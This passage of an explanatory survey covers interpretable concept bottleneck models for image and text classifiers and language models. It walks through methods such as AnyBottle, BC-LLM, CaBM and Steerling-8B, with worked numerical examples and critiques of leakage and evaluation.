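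Zaigrajew and colleagues named concepts the same way as Discover-then-Name, then checked which names were valid. One MSAE had 140 valid concepts out of the thousands in its dictionary. Some of the others may be real concepts that no single word describes. MSAE was a tool for studying CLIP, not a complete CBM, but it could replace the SAE in one. CFM (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) also uses a nested dictionary and applies this kind of decomposition at the scale of a general-purpose vision model.

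Candidate concepts can also be found without an SAE. DCBM (Prasse, Knab and colleagues, 2025) uses a segmentation or detection model to cut the training images into regions, then clusters the encoder's vectors for those regions. Each cluster is a candidate concept. *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2025) uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of encoder vectors A by a product U C. Each row of C is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amounts of the concepts in one image. No entry can be negative, so concepts can add to one another but not cancel out.

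Schrodi and colleagues then scored an image on each concept by cosine similarity. When they removed the blade from a picture of a saw, the score for the blade concept correctly fell, from about 0.5 to about 0.25, but it did not reach zero. Similarity scores generally have this problem. Almost every concept is somewhat similar to almost every image, so all 3,000 of their ImageNet concepts affected every prediction. The label-free CBM with GPT-3's list had the same problem, with an average of 4,238 concepts active per image. Sparse classifier weights don't solve it, because a concept with no weight for one class usually has a weight for another.

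Their solution was to select concepts separately for each image:

selected scores = TopK(similarity − offset)

During training, the model learns an offset for each concept, which is subtracted from the concept's similarity to an image. Suppose three concepts have similarities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.28, with offsets of 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05. Subtracting the offsets leaves 0.45, 0.10 and 0.23, so with k = 2 the selector keeps the first and third concepts, even though the second had a higher similarity than the third. A large offset suits a concept that is similar to nearly every image, because a moderate similarity to it does little to distinguish one image from another.

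With this selector, an average of 42 concepts, or 1.4% of the total, affected each ImageNet prediction, and accuracy fell by only about half a percentage point. On the CUB birds, good accuracy required 32% of the concepts per prediction. The selector shortens each explanation but not the list of concepts, so anyone checking the whole model still has 3,000 to go through. The model also shows each concept as a set of image crops, without a name. When Schrodi and colleagues used GPT-4o to label the concepts, they had to rewrite many of the descriptions by hand, especially for abstract concepts.

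### Labelling concepts with a multimodal model

Matching a direction to the nearest word requires an encoder that maps images and text into the same space, and it usually yields a single word. A multimodal language model, which accepts images as well as text, can instead describe what examples of a concept have in common.

Gong, Zhang and Dou (2026), in *Concepts from Representations*, used this approach in their PCBM-ReD method. They trained an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and collected the highest-scoring images for each concept. A multimodal model described the visual features that help identify each image's category, and a language model condensed the descriptions into candidate phrases. The language model then rated the phrases, giving high ratings only to those that describe visible features, help tell the classes apart, and do not describe the background. The method dropped phrases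 with low ratings.

Many of the remaining phrases overlap, so PCBM-ReD looks for a small set that can rebuild the image vectors. If rⱼ is the CLIP text vector of phrase j, and β holds the amounts of the phrases in each image, the aim is to choose the set that minimises

Σ over images i of ‖aᵢ − Σⱼ βᵢⱼ rⱼ‖²

The method adds one phrase at a time, because trying every possible set would take far too long. At each step it picks the phrase that most reduces the total error, skipping any whose vector is a combination of those already chosen. For each image, it finds a weighted sum of a few phrase vectors that is close to the image's vector, and classifies the image from that sum alone. The weights serve as concept scores.

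The SAE is no longer part of the model by this stage. The phrases came from its directions, but the scores depend on CLIP's vectors for the words. PCBM-ReD therefore has the same weakness as OpenCBM, because phrases can add up to the right vector without describing what is in the image. The selection does shorten the list. Averaged over two datasets of everyday objects and the CUB bird dataset, accuracy almost stopped rising at 300 concepts, and even 50 gave reasonable results. The number needed did not depend on the number of classes.

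The other approach is to use the name to train a new concept detector. De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, presented such a method, M-CBM, developed at MIT and the Polytechnic University of Milan. It starts from a black-box model that has already learned the task in question, such as identifying skin lesions, so the candidates can be more specialised than those from CLIP. The steps are:

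1. Train an SAE on the black box's vectors, with at most four times as many concepts as the vector has numbers.
2. Remove concepts that are almost never active, as long as this hardly affects the black box's predictions.
3. Show GPT-4.1, a multimodal model from OpenAI, ten images that activate a concept and ten that do not, and ask for a short description. Highlights mark the relevant region of each activating image. Half of the non-activating images are chosen to look similar to the activating ones, so that the description has to be specific. Class names are forbidden.
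4. Merge concepts whose descriptions mean nearly the same.
5. Have GPT-4.1 label up to about 1,000 images per concept as showing it or not.
6. Train a new concept layer on these labels, then a sparse linear classifier on the layer's scores.

To decide how much to remove in step 2, the method feeds the rebuilt vectors â back into the black box and measures the share of its performance that survives:

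1 − (L(â) − L(a)) / (L(0) − L(a))

L is the black box's classification loss, and L(0) is its loss when zeros replace every vector. If the loss is 1.0 with the original vectors, 1.3 with the rebuilt ones and 7.0 with zeros, the share is 1 − (1.3 − 1.0)/(7.0 − 1.0), or 95%. The method may remove rare concepts until this share has dropped by about one percentage point.

De Santis and colleagues included step 6 because they regard a concept's name as only a hypothesis about what the SAE has found. Discover-then-Name keeps the SAE's concept even though its name may be wrong, whereas M-CBM keeps the name and trains a detector to match it, so the final concept may differ from the one the black box used. Any information the name doesn't capture is then lost, unless it leaks back in through the new scores.

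The labelling is affordable for small tasks. Naming and labelling cost about 16 cents per concept, or roughly $44 for the 278 bird concepts and $420 for the 2,648 ImageNet concepts. A list of 2,648 is long, so De Santis and colleagues limited how many concepts matter to each decision. They measured this with the number of contributing concepts (NCC). For each image and class, they multiplied each concept's score by its weight for the class, ignored the sign, and counted how many of the largest results were needed to reach 95% of the total. For example, if the contributions are 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the two largest make up 90% of the total and the three largest 96%, so the count is 3. NCC is the average of this count over all images and classes, and a stronger penalty on the classifier's weights lowers it.

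The main comparisons used an NCC of 5, which means that a decision depends on five concepts on average. Some decisions depend on more, and the remaining concepts may still supply up to 5% of the total. MIT's *Improving AI models’ ability to explain their predictions* (2026), a news article about the work, inaccurately describes this as a restriction to five concepts for each prediction. At this setting M-CBM was more accurate than the other CBMs in the comparison, but De Santis says in the article that black-box models still outperform it.

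### Choosing a few concepts from thousands

Limiting the active concepts makes single predictions easier to read, but checking a whole model requires a short list of concepts. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) proposed a way to pick such a list from an SAE's dictionary. The method needs a fixed encoder, a pool of candidate concepts and a black-box teacher model trained on the same encoder's output. For images, the teacher is a small two-layer neural network. The method doesn't need concept labels or an encoder trained on text.

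The encoder produces a vector for each patch of an image, and the SAE scores every patch on 8,192 concepts. An image's score for a concept is the highest score among its patches. AnyBottle can first fine-tune the SAE on the task, so that the teacher makes nearly the same predictions from the rebuilt vectors as from the originals. Selection then proceeds in rounds, and each round normally adds one concept:

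1. Predict the teacher's outputs as well as possible from the concepts chosen so far, using least squares, and compute what remains unexplained.
2. Take the images with the largest unexplained parts. In each one, find the patches that the teacher uses and the current bottleneck ignores.
3. Collect the concepts that are most active in those patches and make a shortlist.
4. Score the shortlisted concepts against the unexplained part, add the best one, and retrain the bottleneck's classifier.

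In the first step, let Y be a table of the teacher's outputs, with a row for each image and a column for each class. Let C be the table of scores for the chosen concepts, plus a column of ones. The unexplained part is

R = Y − C Ŵ

where Ŵ contains the weights that make the squared entries of R as small as possible in total. The column of ones accounts for the teacher's average output. Without it, a concept that is active in nearly every image could look informative simply by matching that average.

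The second step uses gradients to estimate how much each patch matters to the teacher. For the bottleneck, it assigns each concept's contribution to the patch where that concept is most active. If the teacher recognises a chainsaw partly by its chain and no chosen concept responds there, the patches showing the chain are a blind spot. Searching only the blind spots excludes concepts that happen to correlate with the teacher's outputs but respond to other parts of the image.

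The shortlist leaves out concepts found in too few of these images and ranks the others by

δ · log(1 + n)

where n is the number of images in which the concept appeared in a blind spot and δ is its average strength there. A concept of strength 2 in ten images gets 2 × log 11 ≈ 4.8, slightly more than the 4 × log 3 ≈ 4.4 of a concept twice as strong in only two images. This favours gaps that affect many images over isolated oddities.

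The last step scores concept j by how closely its activity cⱼ across all the images follows the unexplained part:

sⱼ = ‖cⱼᵀR‖ / ‖cⱼ‖

The method adds a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Suppose there are four images and one output, and the unexplained remainder is 3, 0, 0 and −3. A concept with scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gets 3/1 = 3. One with scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 gets 3/√2 ≈ 2.1, because it is also active on an image with nothing left to explain. A concept that scores 2, or any other constant, on every image gets 0 because the 3 and −3 cancel. OpenCBM also works through a remainder step by step, but its remainder is part of a class vector. AnyBottle's remainder consists of predictions that the chosen concepts cannot yet reproduce, so it corresponds more closely to a missing concept.

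Selection stops when no candidate passes the filters or scores high enough, when the bottleneck's accuracy is close enough to the teacher's, or when it reaches the round limit. It also stops if neither accuracy on held-out images nor the share of the teacher's output that the concepts explain has improved for several rounds. AnyBottle then returns the concept set with the best held-out accuracy.

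The method trains the final classifier with nested dropout, which uses the order in which the concepts were chosen. At each training step, the method draws a random number l between 1 and the length of the list and sets every concept after the l-th to zero. The classifier therefore learns to predict from the first two concepts, the first twenty, or all of them. At test time, the model can go through the list in order and stop once it is confident enough. It passed 90% confidence after two active concepts for a picture of a gorilla and three for a boxer dog. For a difficult picture of a polar bear, it needed five to pass 50% and 14 to reach 95%.

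Stammer and colleagues tested AnyBottle on six image datasets, including Imagenette, which has ten easily distinguished classes from ImageNet, and ISIC-7, which has seven types of skin lesion. They measured consistency with a score called C², which is higher when the inputs that most strongly activate a concept are similar in meaning. The table compares the patch-level consistency of the full method with that of a method that picked concepts at random.

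| Dataset | Concepts, AnyBottle | Consistency | Concepts, random choice | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagenette | 34 | 0.44 | 185 | 0.27 |
| Dogs-10 | 37 | 0.34 | 129 | 0.28 |
| Machines-15 | 110 | 0.40 | 265 | 0.31 |
| Mixed-20 | 76 | 0.43 | 150 | 0.34 |
| Flowers-102 | 166 | 0.27 | 231 | 0.24 |
| ISIC-7 | 447 | 0.29 | 428 | 0.21 |

A person could check 34 concepts, and perhaps 110. The skin lesion dataset, ISIC-7, needed far more even though it has only seven classes, probably because the images are difficult and the teacher was weak. On Imagenette, Dogs-10 and Mixed-20, the first 27 concepts or fewer were enough to reach 90% of the bottleneck's full accuracy, whereas ISIC-7 needed 135.

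A shorter list of concepts isn't always more coherent. On five of the six datasets, AnyBottle used 16 to 60 times fewer concepts than a linear classifier that used all the active concepts in the same dictionary. Its patch-level consistency was as high or higher on four. It was clearly lower on Dogs-10, and the difference on Machines-15 was within the margin of error.

Stammer and colleagues also compared AnyBottle with four earlier CBMs, including Discover-then-Name and the model by Schrodi and colleagues. AnyBottle used fewer concepts on all but one dataset and had higher consistency in 22 of 24 comparisons. These comparisons used whole images because the other models do not score patches. AnyBottle's consistency drops when judged on whole images, from 0.34 to 0.11 on Dogs-10. The models also had different encoders, so some of AnyBottle's advantage may come from its encoder.

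In ablations that removed the selection steps one after another, the method chose more concepts on average. Over the six datasets, the full method chose an average of 145 concepts with a consistency of 0.36. It chose 166 without the filtering of candidates, and 191 when the restriction to blind spots was also removed. Random choice led to 231 concepts and a consistency of 0.27. This order did not hold on every dataset. On Flowers-102, for example, the method chose slightly fewer concepts without the filtering.

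In the same experiment, the bottleneck with randomly chosen concepts was surprisingly accurate. On five of the six datasets, it came within 1.4 percentage points of the teacher or beat it. On the sixth, ISIC-7, it fell 11.7 points behind, compared with 2.2 for the full method. On the other five, then, careful selection mainly made the list of concepts shorter and more coherent, since a few hundred random directions from the dictionary predicted the classes about as well.

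Fine-tuning the SAE shortened the list for Imagenette from 81 concepts to 34 and raised consistency from 0.31 to 0.44, but it lengthened the list for Mixed-20 from 58 to 76 and slightly lowered consistency. Fine-tuning helped accuracy most on ISIC-7, where the original dictionary, trained on ordinary web images, was a poor match for magnified photographs of skin. Using hard concepts instead of soft ones made every list longer, with Imagenette's growing from 34 concepts to 90.

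Because AnyBottle only chooses from its dictionary, it cannot add a concept that the SAE failed to find, even if the teacher depends on it. It also copies the teacher's mistakes. If the teacher recognises a lesion by the ruler next to it, a concept for rulers will reduce the unexplained part, so AnyBottle may well select it. A short list should make such a concept easier to notice. It also makes more thorough naming practical. Stammer and colleagues used an automated agent that runs experiments on each concept before describing it, but they still recommend that a person check the names.

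The method also works on text, with a language model as the encoder. To judge these concepts, one language model described each concept from the documents that activated it most, and another used the description to predict how active the concept would be in new documents. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activity. For sorting news articles by topic, AnyBottle chose about 94 concepts with an average score of 0.47, while the 31,477 concepts that a linear classifier used from the same dictionary averaged 0.33. Another test used a weaker teacher, a small language model that simply answered a question about the topic. AnyBottle then chose 30 concepts with an average score of 0.09, while the 9,710 concepts that a linear classifier used averaged 0.16.

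## Can language models propose concepts by reading the data?

Concepts found inside an encoder have to be named afterwards, and the names may be wrong. A language model can instead propose concepts as phrases or questions, which are readable from the start. GPT-3 did this for early CBMs, but it was given only the class names. Newer methods give the language model examples, errors or summaries of the data.

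### Proposing concepts from errors

Ludan, Lyu and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretable-by-Design Text Understanding with Iteratively Generated Concept Bottleneck*, introduced the Text Bottleneck Model (TBM), which starts with an empty concept list. Suppose the model is predicting the star ratings of restaurant reviews, and its list so far contains only "atmosphere" and "food quality". A three-star review praises both but complains about a limited menu. A five-star review praises both and also the variety of choices. Both reviews score +1 on each concept, so the model has to give them the same rating. Adding the concept "menu variety" would separate them.

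To find such concepts, the method repeats this loop 30 times:

1. Find training texts that have similar concept scores but that the current model gets wrong.
2. Show GPT-4 these texts, a description of the task and the existing concepts, and ask for a new concept that would tell the texts apart. A second prompt repairs unclear wording.
3. Have GPT-4 score the texts on the new concept, then refit the linear layer that predicts the answer.
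4. Keep the concept if the refitted model improves by more than a set threshold on a random sample of training texts.

Each concept includes a question, the possible answers and a guide to choosing between them. GPT-4 answers the question for each text and quotes the passages that support its answer. The method then converts the answer to +1, −1 or 0.

On three sentiment classification tasks, the TBM averaged 89.6% accuracy, about the same as the 90.0% of a GPT-3.5 model trained on the same tasks. On six other tasks, the TBM averaged 74.5% and GPT-3.5 averaged 82.3%. The gap was widest for fake news, at 75.5% against 95.0%. Ludan and colleagues suggest that sentiment divides easily into separate judgements, whereas in news one judgement may depend on another. For example, whether a claim is true may depend on when someone made it.

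Three of the paper's authors checked the concepts for six datasets. Almost all were relevant to the task, but 25% repeated another concept and 15% leaked the answer because they were direct questions about it. "Customer recommendation", which sharply reduced the error on Yelp reviews, nearly leaks the answer too, since a reviewer who recommends a restaurant has usually given it a high rating.

The loop is also expensive because GPT-4 has to score every text on every concept, both during and after training. Ludan and colleagues used only 250 training texts for most datasets. *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models* (2024) avoids GPT-4 labels and handles datasets of more than 500,000 texts. *ClinStructor* (2025), a method for clinical notes, extracts all its features in one step, which avoids repeated rounds but means it can't use the model's errors to revise them.

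### Letting the data overrule the language model

The TBM never removes a concept it has accepted, and it tests new concepts on the same training data used to propose them. *Bayesian Concept Bottleneck Models with LLM Priors* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2024) introduces BC-LLM, which addresses both problems. It keeps a fixed number of concepts, often about five, and repeatedly tries to replace each one.

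Bayesian methods start with a prior, which is how plausible each possibility seems before anyone looks at the data, and then use the data to update it to a posterior. Nobody could write down a prior over all possible concepts, since even "smoking status" has too many variations to list, such as "has quit smoking" or "substance use". BC-LLM therefore uses a language model as the prior, treating the concepts the model tends to propose as more plausible.

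The language model first extracts short keyphrases from every input, such as "diabetes" from a medical note. BC-LLM then works through the list, one concept at a time:

1. Remove the concept and randomly select half of the data.
2. In that half, find the keyphrases that best predict the answer beyond what the remaining concepts already predict.
3. Show these keyphrases to the language model and ask for about ten candidates, each with a probability. From "chronic kidney disease" and "acute kidney injury", it might propose "Does the patient have a history of kidney disease?"
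4. Have the language model answer the candidate questions for every input.
5. Use the other half of the data to decide whether a candidate should replace the removed concept.

The keyphrases summarise far more examples than a language model could read in one prompt. With a single candidate, the rule in step 5 is

chance of acceptance = min(1, P(held-out answers | new list) / P(held-out answers | old list))

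Both probabilities come from models already trained on the first half. Suppose there are three held-out patients, and the old list gives their true outcomes probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.20. The new list gives 0.8, 0.5 and 0.4, which multiply to 0.16. The ratio is 0.8, so BC-LLM accepts the new concept with 80% probability, even though it fits slightly worse. With hundreds of patients, a clearly worse concept would have almost no chance of being accepted.

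BC-LLM sometimes accepts a worse concept because it is designed to sample many plausible lists of concepts rather than find the single best one. It averages the predictions from the sampled lists, and the share of lists that contain a concept measures the certainty about that concept.

The reason for splitting the data is clearer from the general rule, known as Metropolis–Hastings, in which the ratio is

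[posterior(new) × Q(old)] / [posterior(old) × Q(new)]

Q is the probability that the language model proposes a concept. If the model sees no data, Q is just the prior. The posterior is proportional to the prior times the fit to the data, so the priors cancel in the acceptance ratio, leaving only the fit. This is valid but slow, because most proposals made without data are poor. If we assume the model sees all the data and reasons perfectly, Q equals the posterior and the ratio is always 1. BC-LLM would then accept every proposal, including a real language model's mistakes. Showing the model only half the data leaves the other half for catching those mistakes.

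Feng and colleagues prove that, with enough data, BC-LLM converges to the best list of concepts even if the language model is a poor prior. But the proof assumes that the language model always has at least a minimum chance of proposing a useful missing concept. BC-LLM can use the data to reject bad proposals, but it cannot find a concept that the language model never proposes.

### What the Bayesian method found

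Feng and colleagues first tested BC-LLM on the CUB bird dataset, using 37 tasks. Each task was to tell apart species of the same family. They did not tell the language model, GPT-4o-mini, that the classes were bird species.

| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| BC-LLM | 68.0% |
| Black-box baseline | 66.4% |
| CBM with human concepts and labels | 65.8% |
| CBM with concepts proposed once from keyphrases | 64.0% |
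| CBM with 370 concepts from the label-free CBM's list | 55.5% |
| CBM that adds concepts from errors, like the TBM | 53.8% |

The 95% confidence interval for BC-LLM runs from 61% to 75%, so its lead over the black box and the human concepts could be due to chance. The black box was also weak, since Feng and colleagues trained only its last layer on small sets of photographs. With Claude 3.5 Haiku as the language model, the error-based method reached 64.0% and BC-LLM 66.5%, so the large gap between them in the table depends partly on the choice of language model.

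For the second test, Feng and colleagues took real hospital notes and invented an outcome that depended on whether the patient drank, smoked, used drugs, was unemployed or was retired. They didn't tell the language model what the outcome meant. With 400 notes, BC-LLM predicted as well as a CBM that was given the five true concepts. It didn't settle on a single version of the smoking concept, which is reasonable because several versions had nearly identical scores. The task was easier than most real ones, though, because each concept changed the odds of the outcome by a factor of at least 55.

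The third test was a real clinical problem, predicting which heart failure patients would be readmitted to a hospital. The hospital's existing model used laboratory results and other tabular data. Its AUC was 0.60, meaning that it ranked a readmitted patient above one who was not readmitted 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. BC-LLM added four concepts from the discharge notes of 1,000 patients. On 500 other patients, the AUC rose to 0.64, with a confidence interval from 0.58 to 0.70. The gain is small, and the interval includes the original 0.60.

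Four clinicians then rated the features from each method for clinical relevance, from 1 to 3, without knowing which method had produced them. BC-LLM's concepts averaged 2.5, while no other method's features averaged more than 2.1. Its concepts included a history of drug use and whether the patient had follow-up appointments. The clinicians said some concepts suggested things the hospital could try, such as making sure patients had these appointments. The study didn't test whether doing so would reduce readmissions. Some concepts were new to the hospital's data science team, but a high rating for relevance doesn't mean that a concept was new to medicine.

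### Adding concepts until the residual hardly helps

BC-LLM requires choosing the length of the concept list in advance. *Towards Achieving Concept Completeness for Textual Concept Bottleneck Models* (Bhan, Choho and colleagues, 2025) presents CT-CBM, which lets the list grow and uses a residual channel to determine when it is long enough.

CT-CBM starts from a trained text classifier. Gemma-2-9B, a fairly small language model, tags each text with topics. The method clusters similar topics, such as "demoniac monster" and "diabolic creature", and Gemma names the cluster, in this case "supernatural entities". These clusters are the candidate concepts.

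CT-CBM ranks candidate concepts by multiplying two scores, importance and identifiability. Both use the concept's direction, which is the average vector of texts with the concept minus the average vector of texts without it. Importance measures how strongly the classifier's decisions depend on this direction. Identifiability measures how well the direction detects the concept. To compute identifiability, CT-CBM predicts that the concept is present in the half of the texts that lie furthest along the direction, then compares these predictions with Gemma's labels.

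This measure favours common concepts. The method marks 50% of texts as having a concept, so if only 10% have it, even a perfect direction gives many false alarms. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, then cannot exceed 0.33. A rare but decisive concept may therefore rank low.

The first list is a varied set of high-ranking concepts that covers at least 99% of the training texts. CT-CBM then trains a plain model, which predicts from the concept scores, and a second model that adds a residual channel like the one in post-hoc CBMs. It keeps adding concepts and retraining both models until the plain model performs at least 95% as well as the one with the residual, then discards the residual. The final model therefore predicts only from the concepts, which is a clear advantage over methods that keep the residual.

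Reaching the threshold does not prove the list is complete. If the model with the residual is 90% accurate, the plain model needs only 85.5%, so useful concepts may still be missing. Leakage could also close the gap between the two models, because the experiments trained the concept layer jointly with the classifier. Bhan and colleagues intend the residual to absorb leaked information during training, but the final model has to work without it.

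Across five datasets and three classifiers, Bhan and colleagues found that CT-CBM matched the accuracy of earlier text CBMs with fewer concepts and detected those concepts more accurately. Gemma also produced the labels for CT-CBM's concepts, so detection accuracy here measures agreement with Gemma's labels, which may differ from human judgement.

### Captions instead of a concept list

*Caption Bottleneck Models* (Cagliyan, Ozdemir et al., 2026) applies text classification to images. Its method, CaBM, uses a multimodal Qwen model to write usually five captions for each image. The prompt specifies visible attributes such as colour and shape, and discourages naming the object. RoBERTa, a language model trained here as a classifier, then predicts the class from the captions alone.

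CaBM finds its concepts after training. For training images that the classifier got right, it uses gradients to pick out caption phrases that may have mattered. It then deletes each phrase from its caption and measures how far the score for the correct class falls. If the score drops from 7.0 to 5.5 without "red wing patch", that phrase has an importance of 1.5. CaBM clusters similar phrases within each class, names each cluster after its most central phrase, and ranks the clusters by total importance.

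Cagliyan and colleagues tested whether these phrases were useful elsewhere by using them to replace the language model's concept list in another CBM. With about five effective concepts, accuracy rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points on three datasets. The discovered phrases therefore work as a concept list, but barely better than one written in advance.

### Are captions free of leakage?

Cagliyan and colleagues describe CaBM as leakage-free by construction. They argue that the classifier cannot push hidden information into the captions, because Qwen does not change during training and RoBERTa never receives the image. This prevents one kind of leakage, in which joint training changes concept scores to help predict the answer. Independent training of an ordinary CBM also prevents this kind.

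But captions can contain extra information about the answer before the classifier is trained. Qwen was probably trained on many labelled bird photographs and may recognise a species. Its caption could then include typical features that are not visible in the picture, or wording associated with that species, and so partly convey Qwen's own classification.

The main safeguard is a filter that replaces class names and broader category terms with a neutral phrase such as "the object". This removes the most obvious shortcut, but the filter only matches listed terms, so a nickname, a misspelling or a mention of the usual habitat could still hint at the class. The replacement could also be a clue, because if Qwen's captions include the names of some species more often than others, "the object" will appear more often in the filtered captions for those species.

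Also, the RoBERTa classifier predicts from whole captions, including their word order and style, and the concept list is a summary made afterwards. By the usual definition of a CBM, the bottleneck is the captions, not the listed concepts, so checking the top five phrases for a class does not cover everything the prediction depends on.

The paper does not measure leakage, so its claim that the design is "leakage-free" is untested. One possible test would be to reduce each caption to attributes that people can confirm in the image, rewrite all the captions in the same style, and retrain the classifier. If accuracy fell sharply, the classifier had probably been relying on other information in the original captions.

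Cagliyan and colleagues did test interventions. They took images from the 20 classes with the most errors and added the top concept of the correct class to each caption. Accuracy rose by 12 to 14 percentage points, for example from 41.7% to 55.5% on CUB. This confirms that the phrases influence the classifier, but CaBM had selected them for that reason. Choosing the phrase also required knowing the correct class, so a user who didn't know it could not make the same correction. The experimenters did not check whether the image showed the added feature.

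### What a language model can't say or score

All these methods can find only what a language model puts into words. BC-LLM builds its proposals from keyphrases, which its example prompts limit to two words. CaBM's classifier cannot use a marking that the captions leave out. A language model might never mention a subtle difference in proportion between two species if it has no common name, even though an SAE might find a direction for it. Language models are therefore better suited to finding concepts that are missing from a list than to finding concepts that people do not yet have.

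A readable concept is also of little use if the language model scores it inaccurately. Ludan and colleagues asked crowdworkers to score the TBM's concepts and compared their scores with GPT-4's. The median correlation across concepts was 0.81 for restaurant reviews but 0.32 for fake news. One of the fake news concepts was "fact checking", which GPT-4 had to judge without outside sources.

Such errors also affect which concepts a method keeps, because the method judges a concept by its scores. Suppose a concept perfectly separates two equally common classes, but the language model scores it wrongly for 20% of the examples in each class. That concept alone then gives 80% accuracy, and the method may prefer a worse concept that is easier to score. Errors can also work in a concept's favor. If GPT-4 answers the "fact checking" question from a general impression that an article is fake, the method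 will keep the concept because its scores predict the label well, even though those scores don't reflect any fact checking.

Allowing the language model to give intermediate scores helps somewhat. When Feng and colleagues showed a bird classifier a dog wearing rainbow-coloured wings, the language model gave "vibrant feathers" a score of 0.5, with the explanation that the colours were vibrant but the wings had no feathers. A person reading that explanation would know to ignore the prediction. But these are soft scores, which can leak information, so BC-LLM uses them only when the answer is not clearly yes or no.

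## What did a large language model learn beyond its known concepts?

Most models discussed so far sort images or documents into a fixed set of classes. A language model that writes text has a much broader task, so even a very long concept list will leave out much of what it needs. The largest test of discovered concepts so far is Steerling-8B, an eight-billion-parameter language model from the company Guide Labs, with 33,732 known concepts and 101,196 discovered ones. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company built and tested it.

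The known concepts come from 44 million short passages sampled from the training text, which a language model labelled with 14 million different tags. Guide Labs clustered these tags, had a language model name each cluster, and merged near-duplicates. A smaller network then labelled every passage in the training data with concepts from the finished list. Most entries are topics, such as tenant-landlord law, though about 80 describe tone. In a blind test on 34 concepts, people rated how well each name fitted the words typical of the concept. The language model's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, compared with 3.50 for names written by other people.

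### Known, discovered and left over

Steerling-8B writes in blocks of 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each block starts out blank, and the model fills in whichever position it is most confident about, then the next. For each position it computes a vector of 4,096 numbers, the hidden state h. An ordinary language model would score each candidate token y by the dot product of h with a vector W_y that belongs to the token. Steerling-8B first passes h through a concept module, which writes it as a sum:

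h = k̂ + û + ε

The known part k̂ adds up the vectors of the known concepts, each multiplied by the concept's score between 0 and 1. The discovered part û does the same for the discovered concepts. In the finished model, only the 32 highest-scoring known concepts and the 128 highest-scoring discovered ones count for each token. The last part, ε, is whatever remains after subtracting the other two from h, and it forms a residual channel. Because the output scores are dot products, they split in the same way:

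score of y = k̂·W_y + û·W_y + ε·W_y

Suppose h = (3, 1), k̂ = (2.2, 0) and û = (0.8, 1.2). The residual is then (0, −0.2). For a token with W_y = (1, 2), the known part contributes 2.2, the discovered part 3.2 and the residual −0.4. These add up to 5, the same as using h directly. Each part also splits into single concepts. For example, a known concept with score 0.5 and vector (2, 0) contributes 1.0 of the 2.2.

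The split is exact, but it leaves h unchanged. The step-by-step diagram in *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026) shows that the module removes the concept information to obtain the residual and then adds it back. Unless someone makes edits, the finished model therefore gives the same output as it would without the concept module. Strictly speaking, the model isn't a CBM because it has a residual channel.

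Two training techniques encourage the model to put useful information in its concepts. The first randomly sets parts of the residual to zero, at a rate of 10% in the main run and 30% later, so the model can't fully rely on the residual. The second, used for much of training, often replaces the predicted known part with one computed from the correct labels.

### How the discovered concepts learn

Three losses shape the concepts, in addition to the usual loss for predicting text. The concept loss compares the known concepts' scores with the labels. A label says only that a concept occurs somewhere in a passage, so the loss first combines the scores k₁, k₂ and so on from the blanked-out tokens of the passage:

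passage score = 1 − (1 − k₁)(1 − k₂)(1 − k₃)…

Scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 give 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64. A single high score brings the result close to 1, so the model can learn on its own which tokens express the concept.

The reconstruction loss trains the discovered part to supply what the known concepts leave out. If k̂* is the known part computed from the correct labels, the loss for one token is

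‖û − (h − k̂*)‖²

This resembles the reconstruction error of an SAE, except that it removes the known concepts first.

The independence loss discourages discovered concepts from repeating known ones. It penalises the squared covariances between the numbers in k̂ and those in û, which measure how much they vary together across tokens. A discovered concept that duplicated "tenant-landlord law" would be active in the same passages as the known concept, which would increase the penalty. The loss detects only linear relationships, so it can miss more complicated overlap. The reconstruction and independence losses update only the part of the network that computes the discovered concepts.

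The labels apply to whole passages, so k̂* is the same for every token in a passage about, say, a rental dispute. It encodes the passage's topic, but not whether the next token should be a verb, a comma or "the". The discovered concepts have to supply that information, which probably explains why the model learned the ones it did.

### British spelling, "you" and broken characters

Guide Labs names the discovered concepts after training. It takes the dot product of a concept's vector with every token's vector W_y and lists the tokens with the highest results, which are the tokens the concept makes more likely. If they share a theme, that theme becomes the concept's name.

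Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes a concept named for British English because it promotes "favour", "colour", "analyse" and "whilst". Other concepts cover "you" in several languages, the garbled characters that appear when software misreads a text file, and sentences that begin without a space after the previous full stop. Numbers written as words and numbers written as digits have separate concepts.

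Guide Labs published the top tokens of 50 discovered concepts. Most concern grammar, punctuation or formatting, such as modal verbs, opening brackets and Windows line endings. They fill a gap in the list of known concepts, which is made up mainly of topics. But they are new only because they were not on that list. Modal verbs, for example, are covered in any grammar book.

Some of the names suggest more coherence than the tokens show. The concept for month names also promotes "Nikon", "Rated" and "Modified". Another promotes pieces of negative contractions, such as "wasn" and "isn", together with "affordable", "supermarket" and "delicious". Guide Labs named it "Negation Meets Commerce" and suggested that it reflects phrases like "isn't it wonderful", but it could just as well be a polysemantic concept. The concepts also overlap a lot. Six of the 50 have "However" among their top tokens, including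 those named for formal transitions, narrative transitions and emotional sentence starters. These six may capture different uses of the word or may be near-duplicates, and the top tokens alone aren't enough to tell which.

These names also describe only how a concept affects the output. The British English concept makes "colour" more likely whenever its score is high, but its score isn't necessarily high in British texts. Checking this would require reading the passages where the concept is active, much as researchers name SAE concepts by looking at the images that activate them most.

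Guide Labs compared these token lists with lists for random neuron directions in three other language models, and the random neurons' lists looked meaningless. This is a weak baseline, since nobody expects a random neuron to have a clear meaning. SAE directions from the same models would have been a fairer comparison.

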